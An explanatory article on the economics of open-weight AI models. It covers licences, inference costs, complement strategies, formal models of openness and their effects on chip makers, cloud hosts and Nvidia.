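# Do free open-weight AI models benefit large technology firms?

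## What is an open-weight model, and who is paid when one is used?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, because its developer (the company that trained it) has published the file that makes it work. Most people instead use generative AI through services such as ChatGPT or Claude, which send their text to computers controlled by the developer or a business partner. Models sold only in this way are closed. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 but did not publish its successor, GPT-3. In 2023, Meta began publishing its Llama models and the French company Mistral AI began publishing its own. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since released many of the largest open-weight models.

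Training an open-weight model is expensive but downloading one is free, so it is not obvious who earns money from it. People often suspect that large technology firms profit anyway because they own the computers that run the models. Others suspect that free models undercut those firms. Both could be right, but about different companies.

### Weights, training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model a vast amount of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by the economists Nagle and Yue (2025), describes training a leading model as taking thousands of high-performance chips running for weeks or months. The developer pays this cost once, however many people later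 use the model.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model handles text as tokens, pieces that average around three quarters of an English word. It processes the question's tokens, uses its weights to compute which token is likely to come next, adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is finished. A chip can process the question's tokens together but has to produce the answer one token at a time, which is the main reason sellers charge more for output than for input. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2025, according to Nagle and Yue.

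Each additional answer from a model takes chip time and electricity. Economists call the cost of producing one more unit the marginal cost. A developer that publishes its weights gives away the product of training, but this does not change the marginal cost, which someone has to pay for every answer.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Whoever holds the weights can run the model, compress it, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), or sell access to it. Customers of a closed model never receive the weights, so they have to send their text to outside servers, and the developer can raise the price or retire the model. When Amazon (2026) released an open-weight model, it said customers wanted the control that comes from running a model on their own hardware or customising it.

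"Open source" is a stricter label than "open weight", though companies often use it loosely. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must release the weights, the code used to process the data and train the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The datasets can stay private. Very few well-known models come close to meeting this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the required detail about training data. One exception, from outside the big companies, is Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium published in 2025 with its weights, data and training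 code.

The missing training data matters less to who earns the money than that dispute might suggest, because a company needs only the weights and permission to run a model and charge for it. Nagle and Yue treat open-weight models as "open" on the same grounds, since a free model puts pressure on other models' prices even without its training data.

An open-weight model's licence sets out who may use it and on what terms. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which come from ordinary software, let anyone use, alter and resell the work commercially without a royalty, as long as they pass on the copyright notice and licence text. DeepSeek used the MIT licence for R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which forbids certain uses and restricts very large companies. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active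 users in total in the month before Meta released a version, the company must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. On that wording, a start-up that passes the limit later keeps its rights to the version it already has. Only a handful of companies were ever large enough to need the separate licence, so Llama was free for almost every business, but not automatically for the largest technology firms.

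A licence also covers only the release it comes with. A developer cannot take back files that people have already copied, but it does not have to publish its next model.

### One request, followed to the end

Suppose a lawyer asks a contract-review application to summarise a lease. The lease and instructions total 6,000 tokens, and the summary is 1,000 tokens.

The law firm pays the maker of the application, usually through a subscription, and the application's maker pays for the tokens. For example, the application might use Claude Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for access to many companies' models. Spheron, a firm that rents out computing, reports that list prices for Claude Opus on Bedrock start at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the lease costs 3 cents to read and 2.5 cents to summarise, and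 Amazon and Anthropic divide the 5.5 cents under a contract between them. Anthropic can also sell directly to the application's maker. It then collects the full price but has to obtain the computing itself, much of it rented from cloud companies. It has to pay for training out of whatever remains after the computing bill.

Some applications reach models through an intermediary called a router, such as OpenRouter, which keeps a commission and sends each request to a company that runs the chosen model. The application's maker can use many models through this single connection instead of building and maintaining a separate link to every seller.

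The chip maker, most often Nvidia, earns its money when the cloud company buys the server, and it gets nothing more for each answer the model produces. Its income depends on how many servers its customers order, which depends on how much use they expect.

Suppose the application switches to Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon published on December 1, 2026. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, so the same lease costs 0.9 cents instead of 5.5. The two models differ in ability, so the gap does not reflect openness alone. A host is any company that runs a model and sells access to it. Amazon is both developer and host here, but other companies also host Ergo. Two days after the release, MapleHill Labs' *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers of the model, the cheapest at $0.90 and $2.70. If the application's maker picks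 that one, the lease costs 0.81 cents, and Amazon, which paid for the training, receives none of it unless the host rents Amazon's machines.

With a closed model, one company controls access and can charge for the model as well as for the computing. Hosts of an open-weight model all sell the same thing, and Nagle and Yue observe that they compete mainly on speed and price, which pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. The developer is paid only if it is also a host, while the chip maker, the owner of the machines and the maker of the application are still paid. Nagle and Yue expect a substantial part of the value, and probably of the profit too, to go to the applications, but their data on token sales cannot test this forecast.

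Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose, and attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A host that rents its chips loses from both changes. A company that bought its chips before rents rose is in a much better position, though higher rents don't yet mean a profit if it is still paying off the hardware.

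### Free to download, not free to run

The lawyers might prefer to run the model themselves and pay no host, but they would need chips with enough memory to hold all the weights while the model is working. Developers can store weights with more or less precision. At one byte per weight, a model of Ergo's size, 1.1 trillion parameters, needs 1,100 gigabytes. A good laptop has 32. Nvidia's H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes and its newer B200 has 192, according to *Rent H200* by the rental marketplace CLORE.AI. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves only 28 for the text that the model is working on, while eight B200s hold 1,536.

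Gupta writes in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo's smallest official file takes up 626 gigabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. Even so, the guides for running it start at a server with eight H200 or B200 chips. The model uses only 55 billion of its parameters, one in twenty, for each token. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because all the parameters have to be loaded in case the next token uses different ones.

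Gupta puts the price of such a server at $400,000 to $500,000. At $450,000, written off over four years, that comes to about $9,400 a month before electricity, staff and interest. Renting avoids the upfront cost. Sellers quote rent per chip per hour, and prices vary so much that analysts compile averages. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and surveys of contracts. Renting eight chips for a month, or about 730 hours, comes to 5,840 chip-hours. At an assumed rate of $4 per chip-hour, the server costs $23,360 a month.

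For the $23,360 a month it costs to rent the server, the lawyers could buy about 2.6 million lease summaries from Amazon at 0.9 cents each, or roughly one every second. If they have 10,000 leases a month, Amazon's bill is $90. The server's rent is the same whether it is busy or idle, and a single firm will leave it idle most of the time. A host keeps its machines busy by running many customers' requests on them. Gupta cites one test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice Amazon's price for the hosted model. This is a single test, and the result would change with the rent and with how busy the server was.

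In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other challenge on the list. Maintenance was named by 24% and difficulty of deployment by 23%, while only 17% said the models were not good enough. Companies that run a large model themselves therefore tend to do so for reasons other than price, mainly to keep confidential data on their own machines.

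Small models can run on a user's own device, in which case no host or cloud company earns anything from their use. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, without a signal. But small models are less capable. In Mozilla's comparison on a widely used index of model capability, the best model that runs on a single data-centre chip scored 23 points below the top, while the best one that fits on a single server scored ten points below.

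### Four kinds of large firm

The chain of payments shows why "large technology firms" cannot be one group. A free model reaches their accounts by different routes.

| Kind of firm | Examples | Where the money comes from | What a free model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD | Sales of chips and servers | Cheaper AI may lead to more use, and so to more orders |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba | Rent for computing, and a share of the closed models they resell | More hosting, but fewer sales of expensive closed models |
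| Sellers of closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Subscriptions and token prices | A cheap alternative limits what they can charge |
| Firms that earn from other products | Meta, Apple | Advertising, devices, software | The AI inside their products may cost them less |

Several companies belong in more than one row. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, sells its closed Gemini models and earns most of its money from advertising. A free model can therefore raise profits in one part of Google and lower them in another.

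"Benefit" here means profit compared with a world in which the model had stayed closed. Revenue alone can be badly misleading. For example, a cloud company might have a customer that summarises a million leases a month. With the closed model, the customer's bill is $55,000, and if the cloud company keeps a fifth of that as profit, it makes $11,000. With the open-weight model, the bill is $9,000, and if 30% of that is profit, the company makes $2,700. If the customer would otherwise have used the closed model, the company is $8,300 a month worse off, even though it can truthfully report $9,000 of new revenue from hosting open models. But if the customer would never have paid the closed model's price, the $2,700 is a clear gain. The benefit therefore depends on what the customer would otherwise have done, which company accounts don't record.

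The comparison also depends on which other models are free. If a rival's open-weight model of similar quality was already available, a developer's decision to keep its own model closed would hardly have changed prices and profits elsewhere. A single release can therefore have almost no effect on the large firms, even where open-weight models together have a large one.

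## Why would a company give away a model that is costly to build?

A developer deciding whether to publish a finished model has already spent the training money and cannot get it back. Publishing costs it only the income it could still have made by selling access. A release can therefore make business sense if the company expects it to increase earnings from its other products by more than that amount. Training costs matter when the company decides whether to build its next model, because it will need enough income to cover them.

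### Cheap complements

Two products are complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with cars and petrol. Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, used this idea to explain why large companies were funding free software. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog, Joel on Software. A product is a commodity in this sense when many competitors sell indistinguishable versions of it, which pushes its price down to about what it costs to make. Buyers then have more to spend on whatever they use with it. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the same strategy, says Spolsky was probably drawing on *Information Rules* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

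His best example is the personal computer. IBM built its PC from standard parts and published detailed documentation so that other companies would make cheap complements, such as memory cards and printers. They did, and this helped to sell PCs. But IBM had kept nothing scarce for itself, and competitors used the documentation to copy the whole machine. Microsoft had been careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence to the operating system, and it sold the same system to the makers of the copies. PCs became cheap and hardly profitable, while buyers still needed Microsoft's software.

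The strategy also failed at Netscape, which gave away its web browser to sell server software. The server business did poorly and a later owner dropped it. Spolsky admits that his account of Netscape is shaky, since its managers may have had no such plan. He mostly infers companies' motives from their actions, so his examples illustrate the strategy better than they show how often it works.

Spolsky also points out that a product can be free without being a commodity. Sun Microsystems gave away an office suite, StarOffice, but switching to it from Microsoft Office still took time and effort. A free AI model likewise lowers other models' prices only if customers can switch to it fairly easily.

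### A worked example

Suppose buyers need a model and computing together, and neither is any use alone. The number of units they buy, Q, falls by one each time the combined price rises by one:

Q = 100 − (model price + computing price)

Each unit costs the computing seller 10 to supply. It costs the model seller nothing, because the training is already paid for.

In the first case, one company sells the model and another sells computing. If the model's price is 30, the computing seller does best by charging 40. It then sells 30 units at a margin of 30 and earns 900. If the price of computing is 40, the model seller does best by charging 30, and it also earns 900. Neither can gain by changing its price alone, so economists expect prices to settle at these levels. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, is 450.

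If the model becomes free and the computing seller keeps its price at 40, it sells 60 units and earns 1,800, twice as much as before. If it raises its price to 55, it sells only 45 units but earns 2,025. Buyers still gain at that price, because the combined price falls from 70 to 55 and their surplus rises to 1,012.5. But the price increase of 15 gives the computing seller half of the 30 that buyers used to pay for the model.

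If many companies sell the same computing, competition pushes its price down to 10. Buyers then take 90 units and keep the whole gain.

| Who sells what | Model price | Computing price | Units sold | Model seller's profit | Computing sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller of each | 30 | 40 | 30 | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| Free model, one computing seller | 0 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |
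| One model seller, competitive computing | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 | 1,012.5 |
| Free model, competitive computing | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 4,050 |

A free model raises profits for companies that sell related products and have few competitors. "Computing" in the example covers several businesses, and some have more competition than others. Companies that host an open-weight model compete closely with each other, while Nvidia has far fewer rivals in AI chips, so a chip maker looks more like the example's single computing seller than a host does. The same calculation applies to a firm that earns its money from other products. If Meta's social networks use AI and continue to have few competitors, cheaper AI can raise Meta's profit.

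A company that owned both layers would charge 55 for the pair and earn 2,025 however it split the price between them, so listing the model at zero would gain it nothing. If other companies also have computing to sell, publishing the weights could wipe out that profit, because they could offer the same pair and the price would fall to 10. A cloud company with an excellent closed model of its own is in roughly this position, so it has much less reason to publish than one that has been paying someone else for models.

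### What a company gives up by publishing

Economists first studied this choice in ordinary software. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) argues that releasing code is profitable when it raises a company's profit on a complementary product by more than the company could have earned from selling the code. The paper concludes that a company is most tempted to do this when it is too small to compete or has fallen well behind the leader, because it has little income from the code to lose.

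In the worked example, the model seller would lose 900 by publishing and get nothing back, so it would not publish. If its model were so far behind a rival's that nobody paid for it, publishing would cost it nothing, and even a small benefit elsewhere would be reason enough to publish. The computing seller gains 1,125 when the model becomes free, so it would be willing to spend up to that amount on training a model to give away. This is a reason for a large company to release a model it does not intend to sell.

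Lerner and Tirole use similar reasoning about Intel, which sold chips for PCs, and Linux, the free operating system. If Linux replaced Windows, Intel would sell more chips, so its profit would rise even if it kept its prices the same. But Intel would get this benefit whoever paid for Linux. Suppose three computing companies in the example each had a third of the customers to themselves. Each would gain 375 from a free model, so none of them would pay 600 to train one, although together they would gain 1,125. Lerner and Tirole expected this free-rider problem to limit what companies spend on open-source projects unless the beneficiaries form a consortium. Even so, IBM reportedly spent over $1 billion on such projects in 2001 alone (Lerner and Tirole, 2004, *The Economics of Technology Sharing*).

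The 2004 paper adds a benefit unrelated to complements. Customers may hesitate to depend on a small supplier that might fail or change its product, and publishing the code reassures them that nobody can withdraw it. Open weights offer the same reassurance, which probably helps a young developer more than a company like Google.

Outsiders do less of the development work on open-weight models than on open-source software. Outside programmers repair and extend open-source code, so the company that released it gets some of its development for free. Lerner and Tirole doubted that this would carry over to industries where each component needs a large team and a lot of capital, as training a leading model does. Outsiders can fine-tune a published model, but they don't share the cost of training its successor.

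### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The complement argument applies only to a company with a second product to sell. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, ask whether openness can be profitable for a developer that earns money only from its model. The November 2026 version of their theory has two periods and four parties. An incumbent developer is the only seller of a model in the first period. An application maker adapts the model into a product for users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model of similar ability.

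The incumbent moves first, choosing a high or low fee per unit of use and how open to be. Openness here is a matter of degree and includes anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as documentation, tools and generous licence terms as well as downloadable weights. The application maker then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better product, which gets more use. In the second period both developers announce their terms, and the application maker stays with the incumbent or switches to the other developer.

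For simplicity, a single number, Q, stands for the effort, the quality of the product and the amount of use. The cost of adapting the model in the first period is

cQ² ÷ (1 + openness)

where c sets the general level of costs. Doubling quality costs four times as much, and greater openness makes any level of quality cheaper. The cost in the second period depends on which model the application maker picks:

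- If it stays: cQ² ÷ [(1 + k × first-period use) × (1 + incumbent's second-period openness)]
- If it switches: cQ² ÷ [(1 + incumbent's first-period openness) × (1 + entrant's openness)]

The number k measures how much the application maker's experience with the incumbent's model reduces the cost of further work on that model. After switching to the entrant's model, the application maker gets no benefit from this experience, but it can still reuse the tools and documentation the incumbent published.

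The application maker earns a fixed revenue per unit of use and pays the fee out of it, so its profit is (revenue − fee) × Q, where Q is the amount of use, minus the adaptation cost. The entrant always charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it in the second period, when both developers are as open as possible. The application maker therefore stays with the incumbent if k × first-period use is at least as large as the incumbent's first-period openness. Being more open in the first period brings the incumbent more use in that period, but it also makes it easier for the application maker to leave.

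The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. With Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the application maker will leave. With Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the application maker from leaving. With Dominate, it charges the low fee, so that the application maker uses the model heavily and gains enough experience to stay even though the model is fairly open.

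The table applies the formulas to values from Xu and colleagues' illustrations: revenue of 5 per unit, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

| k | Best strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | First-period use | Second period | Incumbent's total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays | 7.92 |
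| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Stays | 9.49 |

As experience becomes more valuable, openness first drops sharply and then recovers. So a developer may be open because it has given up on keeping its customers, or because it is confident they will stay.

### The openness trap, mergers and subsidies

Some governments favour openness. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from certain duties. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how such rules affect the maker of a general model and a specialist that fine-tunes it. Xu and colleagues consider a rule that requires full openness. This rule changes nothing under Harvest and raises total welfare under Defend, but it can backfire under Dominate.

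At k = 0.26, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough to make the application maker leave in the second period. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period use rises a little, from 13.55 to 14.06, because the entrant's model is now easier to adapt. The combined gains of the developers, the application maker and the users fall from about 159 to 154. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The application maker loses the most, even though the rule might seem to protect it, while the entrant gains.

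With these values, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, a narrow band at the top of the range that the theory covers. It also requires experience with one model to be almost useless with another. In an extension, Xu and colleagues let some experience carry over, and the trap disappears once the carry-over coefficient passes about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of k. They don't estimate how much carries over in practice. The trap is a reason to check how developers would change their prices in response to such a rule, but it is hardly a general argument against openness.

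The paper's result on mergers applies more directly to large technology firms, many of which own both models and applications. If the incumbent and the application maker merge, the fee between them disappears and the application gets more investment. In the main version, however, the merged company must use its own model even if the entrant's is cheaper to adapt. With the values above, the merger raises the pair's joint profit when k exceeds about 0.12 and benefits users when k exceeds about 0.17. Below those levels, the harm from being tied to one model outweighs the benefit of removing the fee. The merged company also chooses full openness, since its application cannot switch to another model. It does not follow that integrated firms will publish their weights, because a company's own engineers can use an unpublished model.

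Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way to the openness rule. A small payment to the application maker for each unit of use can move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the application maker and the users, before counting the cost to taxpayers. But it can also move the incumbent from Dominate to Defend. In one illustration with a subsidy of 0.5 per unit, this switch raises the fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the application maker pays 2.0 after the subsidy, and the model becomes less open. The incumbent's profit rises, while the application maker and its users are worse off.

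### Can a developer charge for an open model?

All of these results assume that the incumbent can set a fee no matter how open its model is. Xu and colleagues say that the fee pays for a hosted service. Their main example is Alibaba, which publishes a Qwen model under the Apache 2.0 licence and also charges for running it on its own cloud. But a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself pays no fee, and the theory doesn't account for self-hosting or rival hosts.

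This omission is harmless for a closed model but matters a great deal for one published under a permissive licence, because other hosts can undercut the developer, as some already do with Amazon's Ergo.

Harvest is the strategy most exposed to competition from other hosts, because it combines full openness with the high fee. If that competition held the fee on a fully open model to 0.5, Harvest would bring in 2.81 instead of 7.81. At k = 0.1 the incumbent could earn 6.79 from Defend, so it would choose Defend and barely open its model. The openness trap would also disappear, because a developer forced to open its model fully could no longer raise its fee, and first-period use would rise slightly instead of falling. However, the incumbent's income under that requirement would drop from 9.49 to 2.81, and it might decide that the next model was not worth training.

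The theory therefore fits a developer that shares documentation and tools but keeps its weights, or one whose customers strongly prefer its own hosting. It fits a freely downloadable model much less well. Leisten (2025) avoids this problem with a theory in which the open model is free. The developer earns its money from a complementary service, such as hosting or business partnerships, according to *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026). Publishing the model is profitable if that service earns enough and if applications built by others increase demand for it. This is Spolsky's argument in mathematical form, and it has the same weakness, because hosting is profitable only if rivals cannot easily copy it.

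### Do developers learn from the people who use their models?

In the theory of Xu and colleagues, the application maker learns from experience but the underlying model never improves. Jamison and Yu, of the University of Florida, assume that the model's developer learns too. Outsiders who adapt an open model may publish training data, methods and reports of faults, which the developer can use to improve its next model. A better model attracts more outsiders, whose work can improve the model after that, so in their theory releasing a model openly is an investment in future ones.

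To estimate the value of this, Jamison and Yu collected data on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored how open each model was and counted how many developers built on it through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Leaving aside fixed differences between owners and random variation, their estimate for the quality of the next model, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

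0.51 × current quality + 0.0005 × number of outside developers + 0.034 × logarithm of the next model's size

A hundred more outside developers are associated with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's quality. That is a large increase, since the average quality of models in this part of the data was about 0.25. But the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models, and a developer whose models are popular may improve faster for other reasons, such as better staff.

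Jamison and Yu find that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost, and they attribute the rest to long-term value. Only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term return. For Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These results are only indirect evidence of profit, because Jamison and Yu did not observe what openness cost or earned. They inferred both from how open the companies chose to be, assuming that the companies were maximising profit. If a company was mistaken to publish a model, its decision would still count as evidence of long-term value. To estimate the costs, Jamison and Yu also assumed that each adopter had a short-term value of 2.5, but their next step put that value at 0.03. They report that repeating the two steps until the values agreed was numerically unstable with their data. The split between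 short-term and long-term returns is therefore very uncertain.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) also treats openness as an investment in faster progress. It considers a company that must choose between publishing a model, so that outsiders help improve it, and selling access for immediate income. The choice depends on how many of the possible applications the company owns. A small company with few products gains little from a better model, so it prefers the income. A company that owned nearly all the applications would have so many resources of its own that outside help would hardly matter. Companies in between are the most likely to publish, and Habibi places even the largest technology firms in this group because language models have so many uses.

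Some of Habibi's data fit this account. Large technology firms were about 20% more likely to publish a model than other for-profit companies, after controlling for other differences. A model that scored ten points above the best existing open model on a 100-point scale was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. People working on language models also did more research after Meta released Llama. This supports the idea that outsiders respond to a release, but it does not show that Meta gained more from their work than its competitors did, since anything outsiders publish is available to everyone.

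### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most over whether new developers can enter the market. The main version of Xu and colleagues' theory assumes that a rival model will arrive. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj use the history of innovation, rather than a mathematical model, to argue that they expect a few large firms to dominate. They doubt that secrecy or patents can keep competitors out for long, but they think that control of complementary assets can. These assets include computing power, the ability to serve models to customers, private training data, and data from a large user base. On this view, start-ups will mostly build applications on top of the large firms' models. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that publishes its models to weaken its rivals, and they had Meta in mind.

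Events have partly contradicted the argument about scarce assets. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026, and Xu and colleagues cite tests in which it performed close to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at its release. New developers can evidently build strong models without a technology giant's permission. But they may not keep the profit, because they or their customers still have to buy computing power. The argument could therefore be right about who profits even if it was wrong about who can enter the market.

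The theories also differ on what an open developer will do when its model catches up with the best closed ones. Lerner and Tirole's reasoning suggests that it will stop publishing because it now has something valuable to sell, and Habibi predicts the same when a model pulls well ahead of the open alternatives. A company with a well-protected complement has less reason to stop, as long as it earns more from that complement than it could from selling access. Xu and colleagues assume that the models are about equally good, and in their account the decision depends on how hard it is for customers to leave. Meta published Llama models through 2025 but kept the weights of its Muse Spark model to itself in 2026, so a large complementary business was evidently not enough to keep its newest model open.

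## Do free models sell more chips?

Chip makers have the simplest reason to welcome free models, because every model needs chips and chip makers earn almost nothing from selling models. In the worked example, the computing seller's profit more than doubled when the model became free, but the example assumed every unit of use takes the same amount of computing. Many open-weight models are also efficient, so each answer takes less chip time than before. A chip maker then gains only if people ask for enough extra answers to make up the difference.

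### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. An engine that burned less coal for the same work was worth installing in more mines and factories, and he thought the extra engines would burn more coal than the improvement saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. It often cancels only part of the saving, but when total use of the resource rises, they call it the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's share price fell sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so many investors evidently expected a weak rebound in demand for chips.

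The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is how much more people buy, in percent, when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, a price cut raises total spending. For example, a company that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million spends $1,000. If the price falls to $1 per million, the company will spend more than before only if it buys more than 1 billion tokens a month.

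| Rise in use | Tokens per month | New bill | Change in spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $100 | −90% | 0 |
| Eightfold | 800 million | $800 | −20% | 0.90 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 million | $1,000 | None | 1 |
| Fifteenfold | 1,500 million | $1,500 | +50% | 1.18 |

For a price change this large, the elasticity in the table is the logarithm of the rise in use divided by the logarithm of the fall in price.

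A chip maker benefits only from the part of the bill that pays for computing. Suppose $4 of the original $10 paid for computing and $6 went to the developer of a closed model, while the whole $1 for the free model pays for computing. If use rises eightfold, the company spends 20% less in total but twice as much on computing, $800 instead of $400. Use has to rise only fourfold for spending on computing to match the original $400. If the free model needed as much computing as the closed one, its price would be $4, and any increase in use would help chip makers. The threat to chip sales therefore comes from models needing less computing, which can happen with closed models too.

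This leaves out what the developer did with its $6. If it spent all that money on computing to train its next model, then total spending on computing started at $1,000 and is 20% lower even after use rises eightfold. Chip makers do best if free models bring in new users without taking much money from the closed developers that order chips for training.

Even without free models, Nvidia would depend on AI use growing as costs fall, because its own chips keep getting more efficient. In February 2026 it advertised that running AI agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task, cost up to 35 times less on its Blackwell Ultra chips than on the older Hopper generation. It also reported that four hosts of open models, Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI, had cut costs by up to tenfold on Blackwell chips. These are best-case figures, and the savings alone don't show whether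 those hosts went on to need more chips or fewer.

### What has happened to use and sales?

Companies publish token counts only occasionally. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month, roughly fifty times as many as a year earlier. The figure shows how fast use can grow, but it is weak evidence about Nvidia or open models because Google mostly runs its own closed models on chips it designs.

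Chip rents are a better clue. Phillips reported that token prices fell in 2026 while rents rose. If efficiency gains had freed more chip time than new use took up, hosts would have had idle chips and rents should have fallen. But training uses the same chips, so the rise in rents doesn't measure only the rebound in chip use for generating answers.

Nvidia's sales of data-centre products rose from $30.8 billion in the quarter to October 2024 to $51.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and $107.6 billion in that of 2026, three and a half times as much as two years before. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that managers also raised their growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70% to about 75%. The fear that efficient models would shrink the market for chips has not come true so far.

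Free models did not necessarily cause the growth. Nvidia reports what kind of company buys its chips, but not which models run on them. Closed developers were expanding at the same time. When Nvidia published its August 2026 results, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attributed the demand to several leading developers growing in parallel, new AI start-ups, open models and robotics, without saying how much each contributed. Many people who now use an open-weight model would otherwise have used a closed one, quite possibly on the same chips.

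Nvidia also finances some of its customers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia used more than $70 billion of cash in one fiscal year, largely to buy shares in partners and customers. Critics call some of these deals circular because a customer can spend the investment on Nvidia's chips. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia disclosed a further $36 billion of commitments to rent computing capacity from smaller cloud companies that buy its systems. Those companies may sell the capacity to someone else if they find a better price. This support helps them order chips before they have found customers, whatever models those customers later run.

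Nvidia also told investors in the same report that it faced some supply constraints. When a company cannot fill all its orders, extra demand makes the queue longer but adds little to that quarter's sales, so even a large effect from open models could take a while to show up in the sales figures.

### Nvidia's own free models

Nvidia also releases free models of its own. Its Nemotron models are language models mainly for agents, while its Cosmos and GR00T models are for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It released the Nemotron 3 family with training data and software libraries, which is more than most developers of open-weight models publish. The data is useful mainly for training or fine-tuning models, which also takes chip time. By September 2026, Nvidia had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Huang's (2026)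 *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*.

Nvidia gives different reasons to different audiences. In the public announcement, Huang emphasised that open models let universities, hospitals and small businesses build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch. Nvidia told investors in its annual report that it had sped up its releases "in support of market development". In the July 2026 report, it added that it believed demand for open models promoted use of its products worldwide. Fortune (2026) made the same connection when Nvidia signed a public letter in favour of open weights. In a summary of its 2026 developer conference, Nvidia quoted the consultancy Bain & Company: "Open ecosystems drive hardware adoption."

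These statements show what Nvidia expects to gain, and they closely match Spolsky's strategy of making complements cheap. They are not evidence that the strategy has worked.

Huang counted the models in an announcement that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. More than 18 million people use the site, and Huang promised that it would keep supporting every developer's models and other companies' chips. Nvidia could profit while keeping this promise because it is the leading seller of AI chips. If the site makes free models easier to find and run, much of the resulting demand for chips is likely to go to Nvidia.

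Nvidia also made a deal in 2026 with Poolside, a start-up that builds AI models for programmers and has published open-weight models under the name Laguna. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license the Model Factory, the in-house software Poolside uses to develop its models. It is also investing $1 billion in the company, at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, and hiring 109 of its staff. The three founders are staying at Poolside.

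The licence fee is hard to explain. It comes to $55 million for each of the 109 people, although it also pays for the software. TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* notes that Nvidia has not explained why the licence is worth so much. TNW had also reported that Nvidia was working towards an open model with a trillion parameters, so it had an obvious use for an experienced team.

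Poolside gave its investors a clearer reason: a leading model would soon need a cluster of chips more than ten times larger, and data-centre space, computing contracts and money were all scarce. Although people wanted its open-weight model, Poolside could not get enough Nvidia hardware to continue alone. This supports the argument by Azoulay and colleagues that start-ups come to depend on firms that control computing power.

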